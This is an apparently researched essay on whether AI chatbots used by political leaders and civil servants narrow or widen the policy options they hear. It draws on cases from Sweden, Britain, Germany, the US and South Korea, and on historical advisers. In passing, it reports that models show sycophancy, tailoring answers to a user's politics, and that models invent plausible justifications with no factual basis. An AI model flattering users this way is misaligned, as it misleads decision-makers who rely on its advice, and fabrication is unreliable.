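# AI advisers to political leaders and the range of policy ideas

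## The question and what would have to be true

Government leaders usually choose among policy proposals that other people bring them, and in the last few years some proposals have come from AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system that a leader or the leader's staff asks for options, assessments or arguments on policy, whether or not it has an official title. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which writes text in reply to typed requests. A handful of companies make the leading models. If many governments come to rely on these models, leaders might hear a narrower range of policy ideas than they used to hear from civil servants, parties and think tanks, or a wider one.

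The answer matters for ideological competition, in which groups with different values and theories of society each want the government to adopt their policies. Elections are the visible part of this competition, but much of the rest takes place when someone decides which proposals the leader will see.

### How ideas reach a leader

Political scientists call the people and bodies who advise a government its policy advisory system. Craft and Halligan's *Policy Advisory Systems* compares those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It includes government departments, the prime minister's office, ministers' political aides, official inquiries, parliamentary committees, consultants, think tanks and international bodies. Some of these work together and some are in open conflict.

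In Britain, civil servants write "submissions", papers that set out a problem and recommend what to do, for the minister's red box of reading. Special advisers, who are political appointees, filter what goes in, according to the Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?*. Ministers can also appoint outside experts, business people to the department's board, and "tsars" who lead on a single subject. Lobbyists, journalists and friends offer ideas uninvited. How ministers choose among outside sources is largely unknown, according to Civil Service World's *How do ministers go about seeking advice from outside Whitehall?*. In Washington, White House staff filter what reaches the president. In Brookings's (2016) description, they have no legal authority of their own, although all presidential authority passes through their hands. Holyoke, who studied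 lobbyists' filings from 1996, argues that presidents mostly let interest groups in when they need help building support for an agenda they already have.

The human system narrows the range of ideas too. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) quotes a former senior official who said that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials" because the civil service had a "monopoly on advice". In a survey of officials reported by ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, a high proportion agreed that ministers' political advisers stymie frank advice. The Institute for Government warns ministers in *Understanding policy making* that their own views will inevitably influence what officials tell them. Having more advisers doesn't guarantee more ideas either. Over some forty years, American presidents added staff and capacity while the proposals on their domestic agendas became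 fewer and less new. Light describes this pattern in *Domestic Policy Making* without assuming that one trend caused the other. An AI adviser therefore has to be compared with a human baseline, the variety that real people show on the same task, and that baseline is sometimes low.

### What changes when staff ask a model first

At a British civil service event in 2024, officials demonstrated Redbox, a chatbot the government had built for its own staff. Redbox analyzed a document about problems in running the electricity grid and summarized ideas for improvement from a report by the energy regulator. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* uses the demonstration to show how the order of work is changing. Officials used to gather evidence for hours or days and build a list of options from it, but now they can start by editing a list that a model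 wrote in seconds. Ministers can also do this themselves, without waiting for officials.

That first list of options has a good deal of influence, because readers will notice a missing option only if they already know it exists. The Institute for Government observes that models tend to give "standard" answers and are unlikely to suggest radical ones unless the user pushes. It also warns that a draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others, so that the minister never learns of a trade-off. But it also expects AI to help ministers learn enough to challenge their officials, and to give officials time to go and see how a hospital runs.

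### How a language model produces an answer

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how these models work. Developers first train a model to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that satisfy written rules. When a user types a request (the prompt), the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

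Suppose the text so far is "The best way to bring down rents is to", and the model gives "build" a probability of 0.6, "cap" 0.3 and "tax" 0.1. Over many tries, about six answers in ten will open with building and one in ten with a tax. Whoever runs the system can change these probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three figures become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the model never chooses "tax", however many times the official asks.

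Post-training acts earlier, by changing the model's probabilities. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the usual methods suppress answers that score poorly for helpfulness and safety, and so push the model towards whatever people perceive as uncontroversial. After reviewing earlier experiments, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) conclude in *Narrowing the Horizon* that research has identified post-training as the main cause of less varied output more consistently than any other factor.

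The prompt also matters, including any documents the user attaches and any web pages the system looks up. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* notes that many news organizations now block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, while some campaign websites remain fully open to them. A model may therefore have access to a candidate's claim but not to the reporting that checked it.

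Material that was rare or absent in the training text is also rare or absent in the answers. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models fifteen Romanian law proposals and had them write the official reasons for each. Another language model judged how close the results were to the real documents and scored the best three models above 4.6 out of 5. They did well on routine matters such as putting EU directives into national law. For proposals that arose from particular local politics, all six produced plausible reasons with no basis in fact.

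### Three measures of range

The range of options is the set of distinct policies that reach a decision-maker with a serious case made for them. A proposal included only to be rejected does not count. "Wider" and "narrower" can still mean several things, which an invented example helps distinguish. A housing minister faces rising rents and asks each of three aides for a briefing.

The short briefing has two options: a legal cap on rents, which the left favors, and the repeal of most limits on what private builders may build, which the right favors. The one-sided briefing has six, all from the left: a rent cap, council housing, a tax on empty homes, a ban on holiday lets, a public agency to buy land, and permanent tenancies. The crowded briefing also has six, three from each side. Those from the left are a grant for poorer buyers, an interest-free loan for nurses and teachers, and matched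 savings for council tenants. Those from the right are a tax break for first-time buyers, a tax-free deposit account, and a mortgage guarantee. All six give buyers more money to spend, and none directly adds a home or changes anything for people who keep renting.

| Briefing | Distinct options | Left / right | Average distance between options (0 = same policy, 1 = nothing in common) |
|---|---|---|---|
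| Short | 2 | 1 / 1 | 0.9 |
| One-sided | 6 | 6 / 0 | 0.7 |
| Crowded | 6 | 3 / 3 | 0.1 |

Each briefing does badly in one column and tolerably in the others. The columns follow a scheme that researchers use in fields far from politics. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, defines variety as the number of types present, balance as how evenly the items spread across the types, and disparity as how much the types differ. For policy advice, the most relevant kind of balance is between political sides. Van Dam adds that variety can't exceed the number of types in the classification. This is a difficulty here because a researcher who files everything in the crowded briefing under "help for buyers" will count one option where the aide counted six.

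Studies of AI output usually measure one of these things, or a blend. Peter and colleagues study climate policy, with homelessness and poverty as a second case. They extract the key phrases from a model's answers and convert each into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together, then average the distance over all pairs. Repeated phrases are counted each time and lower the score, so it mixes variety with disparity. It doesn't measure political balance, so the one-sided briefing would score well.

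A smaller range of options can also be a better one. If a seventh option in the crowded briefing relied on counting the same money twice, the minister would lose nothing when a model left it out. Peter and colleagues say that homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas or texts across a group, is not a problem in itself, since post-training should remove toxic and inaccurate answers. But counting the options doesn't show whether a missing proposal failed on arithmetic or was merely unfashionable, so somebody has to examine what was left out.

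### The worry in five steps

The claim that AI advisers will narrow what leaders hear is really several claims, and each could turn out false separately.

1. Leaders and their staff rely on AI systems for options, and not just for summaries and letters.
2. A system offers less variety than human sources did.
3. The systems in use overlap, so that asking a second one adds little.
4. Users adopt what the system offers.
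5. Human sources of rival ideas lose access to leaders, or lose their money.

Reliance on AI advice is easy to overstate. Sweden's prime minister has spoken of asking AI for a "second opinion", and more than 221,000 British civil servants took part in AI training between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the training covered correspondence as well as drafting advice, and an official who uses a model only to tidy letters does not affect the range of policy options.

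Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the market creates some pressure for models to produce unusual ideas, because companies want models that can make scientific discoveries. But they think this pressure is weak in cautious settings such as government communications, where people prefer consistent, low-risk language. They also note that rivals can attack a newspaper's slant in public, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private.

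Overlap between models would turn one office's habit into a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that make the same choices and errors. It would also make the easiest check on a model's list, asking another model, less reliable. An aide who doubts the first list will probably try this, and will trust the list more if the two models agree. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* warns that apparent consensus among officials may only reflect converging chatbot answers. Overlap would also reduce the variety of policies between countries. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati et al., 2025) points out that even small, insular groups generate variation from their own experience, and that a globally shared system may preempt it. For example, twenty leaders who each rely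 on a different narrow circle can still try different housing policies and learn from the results.

Whether users adopt an AI's suggestions probably depends on what they delegate to it. In software, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI assistants standardized the style and details of code while the overall approaches stayed diverse, and attributes this to what programmers delegated. By that logic, a minister's office is more likely to adopt an AI's policy ideas when it asks what to do about rents than when it asks for a clearer draft of its own proposal.

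Governments have lost human sources of advice before, for reasons unrelated to AI. As British ministers turned to think tanks, charities and consultants, civil servants became less close to ministers, and Policy & Politics' *The transformation of policy advisory systems* (2020) records a fall in civil service numbers from about 470,000 to 380,000 between 2010 and 2016. Governments manage advice this way, by privileging some advisers and marginalizing others, according to *Theorising policy advisory system management approaches and practice*. Human advice could also be lost more slowly, as officials' skills decline. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarizing evidence, the Institute for Government notes, and models do those tasks fastest. An office whose staff stop doing them may eventually have nobody who can spot a missing policy option.

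The full worry requires all five steps to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about one in three (0.8^5). They are probably not independent, since an office that relies heavily on AI is also more likely to adopt its answers and stop consulting outsiders. A milder version requires only three steps, because reliance, lower variety and adoption are enough to narrow the range of ideas in a single office. Overlap would spread the narrowing across governments, and the loss of human rivals would make it hard to reverse.

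### Two rival expectations

One competing hypothesis is that AI widens the range of ideas for leaders who have few advisers. A legislator with one assistant, or a minister in a very small state, may hear little beyond the party line and the views of lobbyists. Lucau and Voicu allow that a model could raise considerations that such a leader would never otherwise have encountered. If this is right, the gains should be largest where staffs are smallest, and should shrink or reverse where staffs are large. The Romanian results suggest a limit, though. Small countries have the least text about their own politics for a model to learn from, so their leaders might gain many general options but few suited to their country.

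The other hypothesis is that AI adapts to each leader's views. Models show sycophancy, a tendency to fit the answer to what the user seems to believe or want. In one small trial by AlgorithmWatch, changing which politician's office was asking reversed the position that the evidence supposedly favored. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect systems that remember their users to harden existing views over time. Leaders of different parties would then receive different briefings that suit what they already believe. A mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) has the same two possible outcomes, though for writing style rather than policy. An assistant that everyone shares draws its users towards one common norm, while a personalized one can leave each writer with a separate norm.

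Mirroring and shared narrowing can also happen together. Leaders then reach opposite conclusions but use the same vocabulary and start from the same short list of problems. The two effects are hard to tell apart inside a single office because both shorten the list the leader sees. To distinguish them, a researcher has to ask the AI the same question on behalf of leaders with different politics and compare the briefings.

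## What is known about leaders' use of AI

The worry applies only if leaders and their staff ask AI systems for policy options, and not just for help with wording letters. The evidence on whether they do comes from interviews, a few released prompts, leaks, and government announcements about software, none of it very good. Politicians choose which habits to mention in interviews, leaks usually rest on one person's memory, and software announcements give the number of users but not what they typed.

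### What leaders say about themselves

Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He said he used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, critics objected that nobody had voted for a chatbot, and his spokesperson replied that no sensitive information went into it.

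If Kristersson asks those two questions as he describes, they should widen his range of options, because one brings in policies from abroad and the other a case against his own government's position. He uses the AI for a second opinion, so his officials and party had presumably already made their proposal. But nobody outside his office knows what the answers were or whether any of them changed a plan.

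Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has described using AI more heavily. He told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day structuring his thoughts with Claude, the AI system of the American company Anthropic. He gives it loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and starts again, usually for four or five rounds. If he asks for new ideas in every round, he gets eight to fifteen suggestions from one system in one sitting. Of all the leaders who have talked about their use of AI, he comes closest to the kind of use the worry is about, because he regularly asks for ideas. But he still starts with his own ideas instead of asking the model to come up with them from scratch.

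AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, used freedom-of-information law to ask Wildberger's ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had so far not used any chatbots in his role as minister. Both accounts could be true if the ministry considers his thinking private, but AlgorithmWatch doubts that a digital minister's thoughts about his work could fall outside his job. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellor's office had missed its deadline by the time the group published its findings.

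The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on the "active pension", his government's plan to encourage people to work past retirement age, and was astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording. He gave no details of the tool. His government had already decided on the policy, so the AI was probably helping to write the law rather than choose the policy.

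American politicians vary in how much they disclose about their use of AI. On September 13, 2026, a reporter on the flight home from Ireland asked Donald Trump how he used AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026). Trump said that he did use it, but when pressed on how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Senator Tommy Tuberville was more open, saying that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programs. He uses it to learn rather than to get advice, but what a senator is taught about Medicare's problems has some influence over which solutions will seem sensible to him. Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended her staff after text from Claude mistakenly appeared in the summary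 of an amendment to a defense bill.

### Seven questions from a British minister

Released prompts are better evidence than interviews because the politician didn't write them for an audience. The best-known set comes from Peter Kyle, who was Britain's technology secretary at the time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) contains seven questions he asked ChatGPT in his ministerial role, and the answers. In two of them, he asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. In another two, he asked what "digital inclusion" means. He also asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum".

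Kyle's remaining question, which was about policy, was why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT listed ten causes, including cost, a shortage of skills and doubts about whether the investment would pay off. It then offered five solutions, which he had not asked for: awareness campaigns, affordable ready-made products, government grants and subsidies, training programs, and collaboration with technology companies.

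All five options would get more businesses to use AI sooner. The list leaves out the case for letting businesses decide for themselves, which a free-market minister might have wanted to hear, and the case for giving workers a say in how their employers introduce AI, which a trade unionist might have wanted. Some of this narrowness comes from Kyle's wording, since he asked why adoption was "so slow", which already treats slowness as the problem. His own officials might also have written the same five points, but the release doesn't include any briefing from them on the subject for comparison.

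How the records were released affects how far the sample can be trusted. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had refused a January 2025 request for Kyle's entire ChatGPT history because it would include personal conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). A narrower request, for what he had asked as secretary of state, arrived on the day of the refusal and succeeded a month later. Somebody had to decide which conversations were ministerial, and outsiders can't check how. The British government rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", AlgorithmWatch reports. The group found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland.

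### The Oval Office and the tariff formula

Less than three weeks after Trump declined to explain his use of AI, TIME published *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a long profile that describes an undisclosed meeting between Trump and Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump spent hours in the Oval Office asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, about his presidency and his legacy. At the time he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was in the room recalled Grok answering that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month. Crowds did celebrate, and he reportedly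 came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious".

The account of the exchange rests on that one unnamed official, and later news stories and letters repeat it without adding a second witness. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump also asked for a forecast, not a list of options, but a forecast can still settle a choice. A president who is considering a raid and hears that the local people will cheer has one less objection to worry about. Human advisers might well have told him the same. They might also have raised what would happen after the cheering, but nobody has reported whether they did. The more lasting effect may be on Trump's trust in the chatbot, because people remember a correct prediction even though it is very little evidence that the next one will be correct.

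Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on October 28 to demand that he keep records of AI chats. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) argue that any prompt the president or his staff submit in the course of official duties and the answer to it are both presidential records. By law, such records belong to the United States. The request covers Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and is part of an inquiry into whether Grok has influenced White House policy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times.

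Raskin and Garcia are Trump's opponents and wrote a week before an election, so they had a strong incentive to play up the story. But one of their arguments holds regardless of what happened in the Oval Office. They write that Musk had Grok changed in 2025 to stop it giving "politically correct" answers, and that he has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. A human adviser can also have conflicts of interest but advises only one president, whereas the owner of a popular model can change the advice every user receives at once, and the users may not notice.

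In an earlier American case, no witness has reported that AI was used. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world, and observers soon worked out the formula. It divided the US trade deficit in goods with each country by US imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. For example, if the United States buys $100 million of goods from a country and sells it $40 million, the deficit is $60 million, or 60% of imports, so the tariff is 30%. A very poor country that sells to the United States but can't afford to buy much in return gets a high tariff, which is one reason the tariffs looked odd.

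Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch presents this as an extreme example of chatbots influencing a government, but admits that the influence can't be proven. The match is fairly weak evidence. The formula is close to the simplest one that makes tariffs rise with deficits, so an aide could have arrived at it alone. Chatbots also learn from what people write, so the aide and the chatbot could both have taken it from the same source. If the formula did come from a chatbot, officials left out the chatbots' warnings that it was very simplistic and carried many risks, and so would have done at least part of the narrowing of the range of ideas themselves.

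### One chatbot and two sides in Seoul

The most detailed public example comes from South Korea, where the president himself published an AI's answer. By custom, the heads of the agencies that investigate and prosecute crimes did not attend cabinet meetings, but President Lee Jae Myung wanted them there. On October 20, 2026, Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a meeting that Lee chaired. The opposition protested that Kim should keep his distance because his agency might one day have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

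The next day Lee replied on X to a user who had criticized the invitations for a different reason, that prosecutors would never be loyal to Lee, whatever meetings he let them into. Lee wrote that democratic control of the agencies matters as much as their independence. Under the heading "I asked Gemini", he posted an answer from Google's AI system. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) summarizes the answer as saying that keeping the two agency heads out of cabinet would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority. The post relied in particular on Article 11(1), under which the president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies.

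Politicians from the People Power Party, the main opposition party, promptly asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won asked whether the attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and the answer was that it could make their independence appear compromised. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

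Others turned to Lee's criminal trials on corruption allegations, which have been on hold since he took office. The opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, said that, according to Gemini, the trials should of course resume. Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, posted an answer saying that Lee would eventually have to stand trial. Lee Jun-seok, of the small Reform Party, suggested that if the president meant to govern by asking Gemini, the country might as well make Gemini president.

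Lee defended himself on October 22, saying he had cited Gemini because his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts, not because he lacked an answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said the president had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. That may be true of this post, but The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* reports that Lee told Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, in April that he frequently uses Gemini. What else he asks it is not public.

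Much of the disagreement between the answers came from differences in the questions. Lee's office said he had asked about the law, while Kim Jae-won asked about public confidence. Both answers could be right, since a president can have the legal power to invite an investigator and still damage public confidence by doing so.

Gemini's answer also depended partly on chance. For *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, the HuffPost Korea reporter 김 (2026) asked Gemini how to view the attendance in light of the constitution and the Act. The reply laid out the arguments for and against. 김 then restarted Gemini and asked the same question, and the new reply condemned the attendance as something close to a toxic clause that would disable the investigators' political independence. A model picks its words partly at random, so one answer to a contested question is only one of many it could have given.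 A politician can also keep asking until a useful answer appears, and people who see only the posted answer can't tell how many attempts came before it.

The episode counts against the simplest version of the worry, that everyone who asks the same system gets the same answer. It fits better with the rival expectation that each leader gets answers that suit his side. But these politicians had already taken their positions, and they used Gemini as an authority to quote at each other rather than to look for a policy. The press reports don't mention anyone using it to find a compromise, such as having the agency heads attend only when the agenda doesn't involve investigations. The opposition could reply only because Lee had made his answer public. If he had asked Gemini in private and acted on the result, nobody else would have known there was an answer to dispute.

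A Korean news agency asked Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics and governance of AI, about the affair, and she published her full replies in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson 2026). She doesn't think there is a simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well. In her view, the public is protected when powerful people work within a network that holds them to account, and this matters more the more powerful they are. She also thinks that people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder because, even when one lists its sources, there is no reason to believe that it generated its answer from them. A reader can still look up the sources and see whether they support the answer.

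Lee deserves more credit than his critics gave him. He named the system and showed what it had produced, and other people were testing it within hours, whereas Wildberger's ministry and Trump gave the public nothing to test.

Bryson adds that a leader who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow two sets of rules, those for using AI well and those for making such decisions well. When Bryson can't easily get what she needs from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries, much as she would take a hard problem to colleagues from different fields. This approach works only to the extent that the models are independent, and in Seoul the president, his opponents and the reporter all used Gemini.

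### What officials use

Leaders who never use a chatbot can still receive AI advice through their staff. The letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats cites a CNN story about a near miss. An intelligence report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military, presumably unaware that AI was involved, prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

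Britain's Redbox, the chatbot that officials demonstrated on the electricity grid, is one of the better-documented staff tools. It was a "wrapper", a program that passes the user's request to another company's model and displays the reply. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Wrappers like this add better data security and some ready-made formats, such as a note for the cabinet. In the summer of 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly one per user each working day. Some officials no doubt used it far more than others, but on average they used it only occasionally.

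By October 2025 the government was closing down Redbox. Microsoft had made its Copilot Chat freely available to many departments, so there was less reason to maintain a separate tool. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini. The Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. AlgorithmWatch, which collected these details, warns that what governments use will change over time.

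The Swiss government's own tool, GovGPT, runs on Llama, a model that Meta lets others download. The German states of Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg have similar tools, called LLMoin and F13.

The table lists the cases for which reports identify both the user and the company behind the model. The entries for staff describe 2025.

| User | Tool | Company behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kristersson, Sweden | ChatGPT and Le Chat | OpenAI and Mistral |
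| Kyle, UK | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Wildberger, Germany | Claude | Anthropic |
| Lee, South Korea | Gemini | Google |
| Trump, US (one official's account) | Grok | Musk's AI company |
| UK officials, until late 2025 | Redbox | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK Cabinet Office | Gemini | Google |
| UK Ministry of Justice | ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI |
| Swiss federal officials | GovGPT | Meta |

The nine rows name six companies, all American except Mistral. OpenAI appears in four rows. Including Tuberville and Luna's staff would add one user each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Copilot would probably add to OpenAI's share too, because Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models, so two departments using differently named products may be getting answers from the same models. The table covers only cases that became public, mostly in countries with a free press and close ties to the United States. A similar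 list for Beijing would presumably name Chinese companies. Still, leaders in Stockholm, London, Berlin and Seoul already share a few suppliers.

The advice a minister hears also depends on how suppliers are spread within the government. Redbox put two companies' models behind one tool. After the change, the British government still had several suppliers, but an official in the Cabinet Office would probably see mostly Gemini, and a colleague in the Ministry of Justice mostly ChatGPT. This may keep some variety between departments while reducing it inside each one. It could work quite well for a proposal that passes through several departments, since they could object to each other's drafts, but it would not help with a decision that one office makes alone.

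Some governments dislike depending on American companies for other reasons. Germany's federal guidelines on AI include "digital sovereignty", which here means avoiding such dependence. Running a downloaded model such as Llama on government computers gives a country more control over its data and prevents the supplier from changing the model overnight. It does less to widen the range of policy options, because the model's tendencies still come mainly from Meta's training. The number of suppliers is also a weak measure of that range. Models from six companies could give very different advice or nearly the same advice, and contracts contain no information about how much their answers differ.

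### What the records leave out

Britain, Germany and Switzerland all keep public registers of AI tools that their governments develop or buy. The registers can show that a tool exists, but not what officials ask it. Official information also has gaps. For example, Swiss media mentioned GovGPT repeatedly, while government websites did not. When members of the German party Die Linke put parliamentary questions about AI to the federal government, its October 2025 reply mostly referred them to material it had already published. Officials also use chatbots without formal rules or oversight. AlgorithmWatch cites research that calls this "shadow use" and describes undocumented use as already widespread.

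The known cases are not enough to estimate how common AI advice is among leaders, and they could make it look either more or less common than it is. Kristersson and Lee met with criticism and ridicule for being open about their use, which gives other leaders a reason to keep quiet about theirs. But a digital minister benefits from sounding enthusiastic about digital tools, so the figure of one to two hours a day may be too high. Private use is probably a good deal more common than the public cases suggest, but much of it may resemble Kyle's questions about podcasts and definitions more than Wildberger's search for ideas.

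The bigger gap in the evidence on the range of options is that no public record compares the options a leader saw before and after the office began to use AI. Kyle's release includes the chatbot's suggestions but not the officials' papers, and the account of Trump's meeting includes neither a transcript nor his staff's advice. A proper comparison would take the briefings that one office received on similar decisions in both periods and count the distinct options in each. It would also need a second office that had not adopted AI, because elections, crises and new ministers change the options too. Governments hold most of the necessary papers, but they tend to withhold advice to ministers from the public for many years.

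## Historical evidence from courts and presidencies

Governments have made public a good deal of their older advice to leaders, and for more than two thousand years people have written about how rulers use advisers. This material includes cases in which a leader's range of options shrank and someone later worked out why. Some of the causes could also apply to an AI adviser, though historical cases can't settle how a chatbot affects the range of options a minister considers.

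### How many advisers a ruler needs

*Kautilya's Arthashastra*, an Indian manual of government from roughly two thousand years ago, reviews earlier teachers' opinions on how many people a king should consult. Bharadvaja says the king should decide alone, because ministers have ministers of their own and secrets pass from one to the next. Visalaksha replies that one person can't see enough, and that a wise man will use even a child's sensible remark. Parasara suggests that the king get advice while keeping his plans secret by asking about an imaginary case that resembles the real one. Pisuna objects that ministers answer such questions half-heartedly. Kautilya settles on three or four ministers. He argues that a single minister does as he likes and may reach no clear conclusion on a complicated issue, while two can combine against the king or endanger him by quarreling. With more than four,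 reaching a decision and keeping it secret are both difficult.

Kautilya's rules for spies are at least as relevant to AI. The king should believe a report when three different sources give the same version, and the resident and wandering spies should not know each other, presumably so that they can't coordinate their stories. Three aides who asked the same chatbot a question would fail this test of independence, even if their reports matched. But Kautilya weakens the rule somewhat by having the king secretly punish or dismiss spies whose reports often differ, which gives each spy a reason to report whatever the others are likely to.

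In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, argues that a ruler can escape flatterers only by letting people tell him the truth, but that he loses respect if everyone may do so. He therefore advises a prince to choose a few wise men, question them about everything, let them speak freely on what he asks, and listen to nobody else. This should get the prince honest answers, but he would miss any policy that none of those few advisers thought of.

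Machiavelli also doubts that good advisers can rescue a poor ruler. Advisers will disagree because each has his own interests in mind, and a prince without judgment won't know how to reconcile them. He might do well to hand everything to one very prudent man, but that man would soon take his state. In the previous chapter, Machiavelli ranks minds by whether they understand things unaided, understand what others explain, or do neither, and he considers only the last kind useless. A leader of the middle kind gains the most from a wide range of advice.

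*Han Feizi*, a Chinese book from the third century BC, is mostly the work of Han Fei, who assumed that ministers serve a ruler only for gain. He wrote that if a ruler reveals what he wants, ministers will "put on the mask that pleases him". His example was King Ling of Chu, who liked slim waists, which led many people in his state to half-starve themselves. Han Fei also wrote that attendants guess the ruler's wishes before he knows them himself and answer "in identical phrases", and that ministers bribe those attendants to influence the ruler. He advised rulers to hide their likes and dislikes, wait for proposals, and compare each minister's promises with the results.

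Han Fei was not trying to encourage varied advice. He refused to call a man loyal who opposed his sovereign with harsh criticism, and he wanted ministers punished for achieving more than they had promised as well as for achieving less. Under such rules, a minister does best by proposing something modest and predictable. *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines, 2013) finds a deeper problem, which is that Han Fei's system passes power over policy to the entourage he distrusted. He saw the ruler's own inadequacy as the main threat to the ruler's authority, so he tried to keep the ruler's personality out of policy almost entirely, but somebody still has to make policy.

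### Officials paid to object

Imperial China paid some officials to criticize the ruler. McMullen's *Memorials and Essays* (2012) describes how "remonstration", the duty to submit critical advice to a superior, worked under the Tang dynasty (618–907). The emperor needed this advice partly because he was poorly informed, with fewer than 20,000 officials governing at least 50 million people and unreliable reports coming up through the hierarchy. Empress Wu therefore added new posts, called remembrancers and omissioners, whose holders had to point out bad appointments, unsuitable laws, uncontrolled taxes and popular grievances. They ranked low but followed the emperor and his chief ministers into the inner discussions after the large audiences. The poet Bai Juyi, who held one of these posts, thought the low rank was deliberate, because young officials with few political ties could criticize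 more freely.

Critics at court could supply steady criticism without adding many new policy options. They judged policy by ancient standards that everyone at court already accepted, and McMullen calls them "mediators not originators of ideas". Some subjects became safe through repetition. Officials warned one emperor after another against too much hunting and too many palaces, and the emperor would reply with a gift or a stock phrase of approval. Warnings about the crown prince's education were riskier because the emperor and his officials were competing for influence in that area.

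Rulers and ministers also found ways to silence the critics. Li Linfu, an eighth-century chief minister, made them report to the chief ministers before going to the emperor, and banished one who resisted. In 773 an emperor asked for views on taxation, received more than a hundred replies within ten days, promised to read them all, and never released them. The dynasty several times banned critics from signing a protest jointly, calling this factionalism, so each had to take the risk alone. Empress Wu wanted the new channels largely to detect subversion, and she authorized a reign of terror while expanding them.

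Later emperors could suppress dissent more directly. In the 1520s the Jiajing emperor of the Ming dynasty insisted on imperial honors for his late father, who had never reigned. About 250 scholars protested outside the palace, and 17 died after guards beat them, according to Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History*. EBSCO reports that the emperor had 134 officials flogged and jailed.

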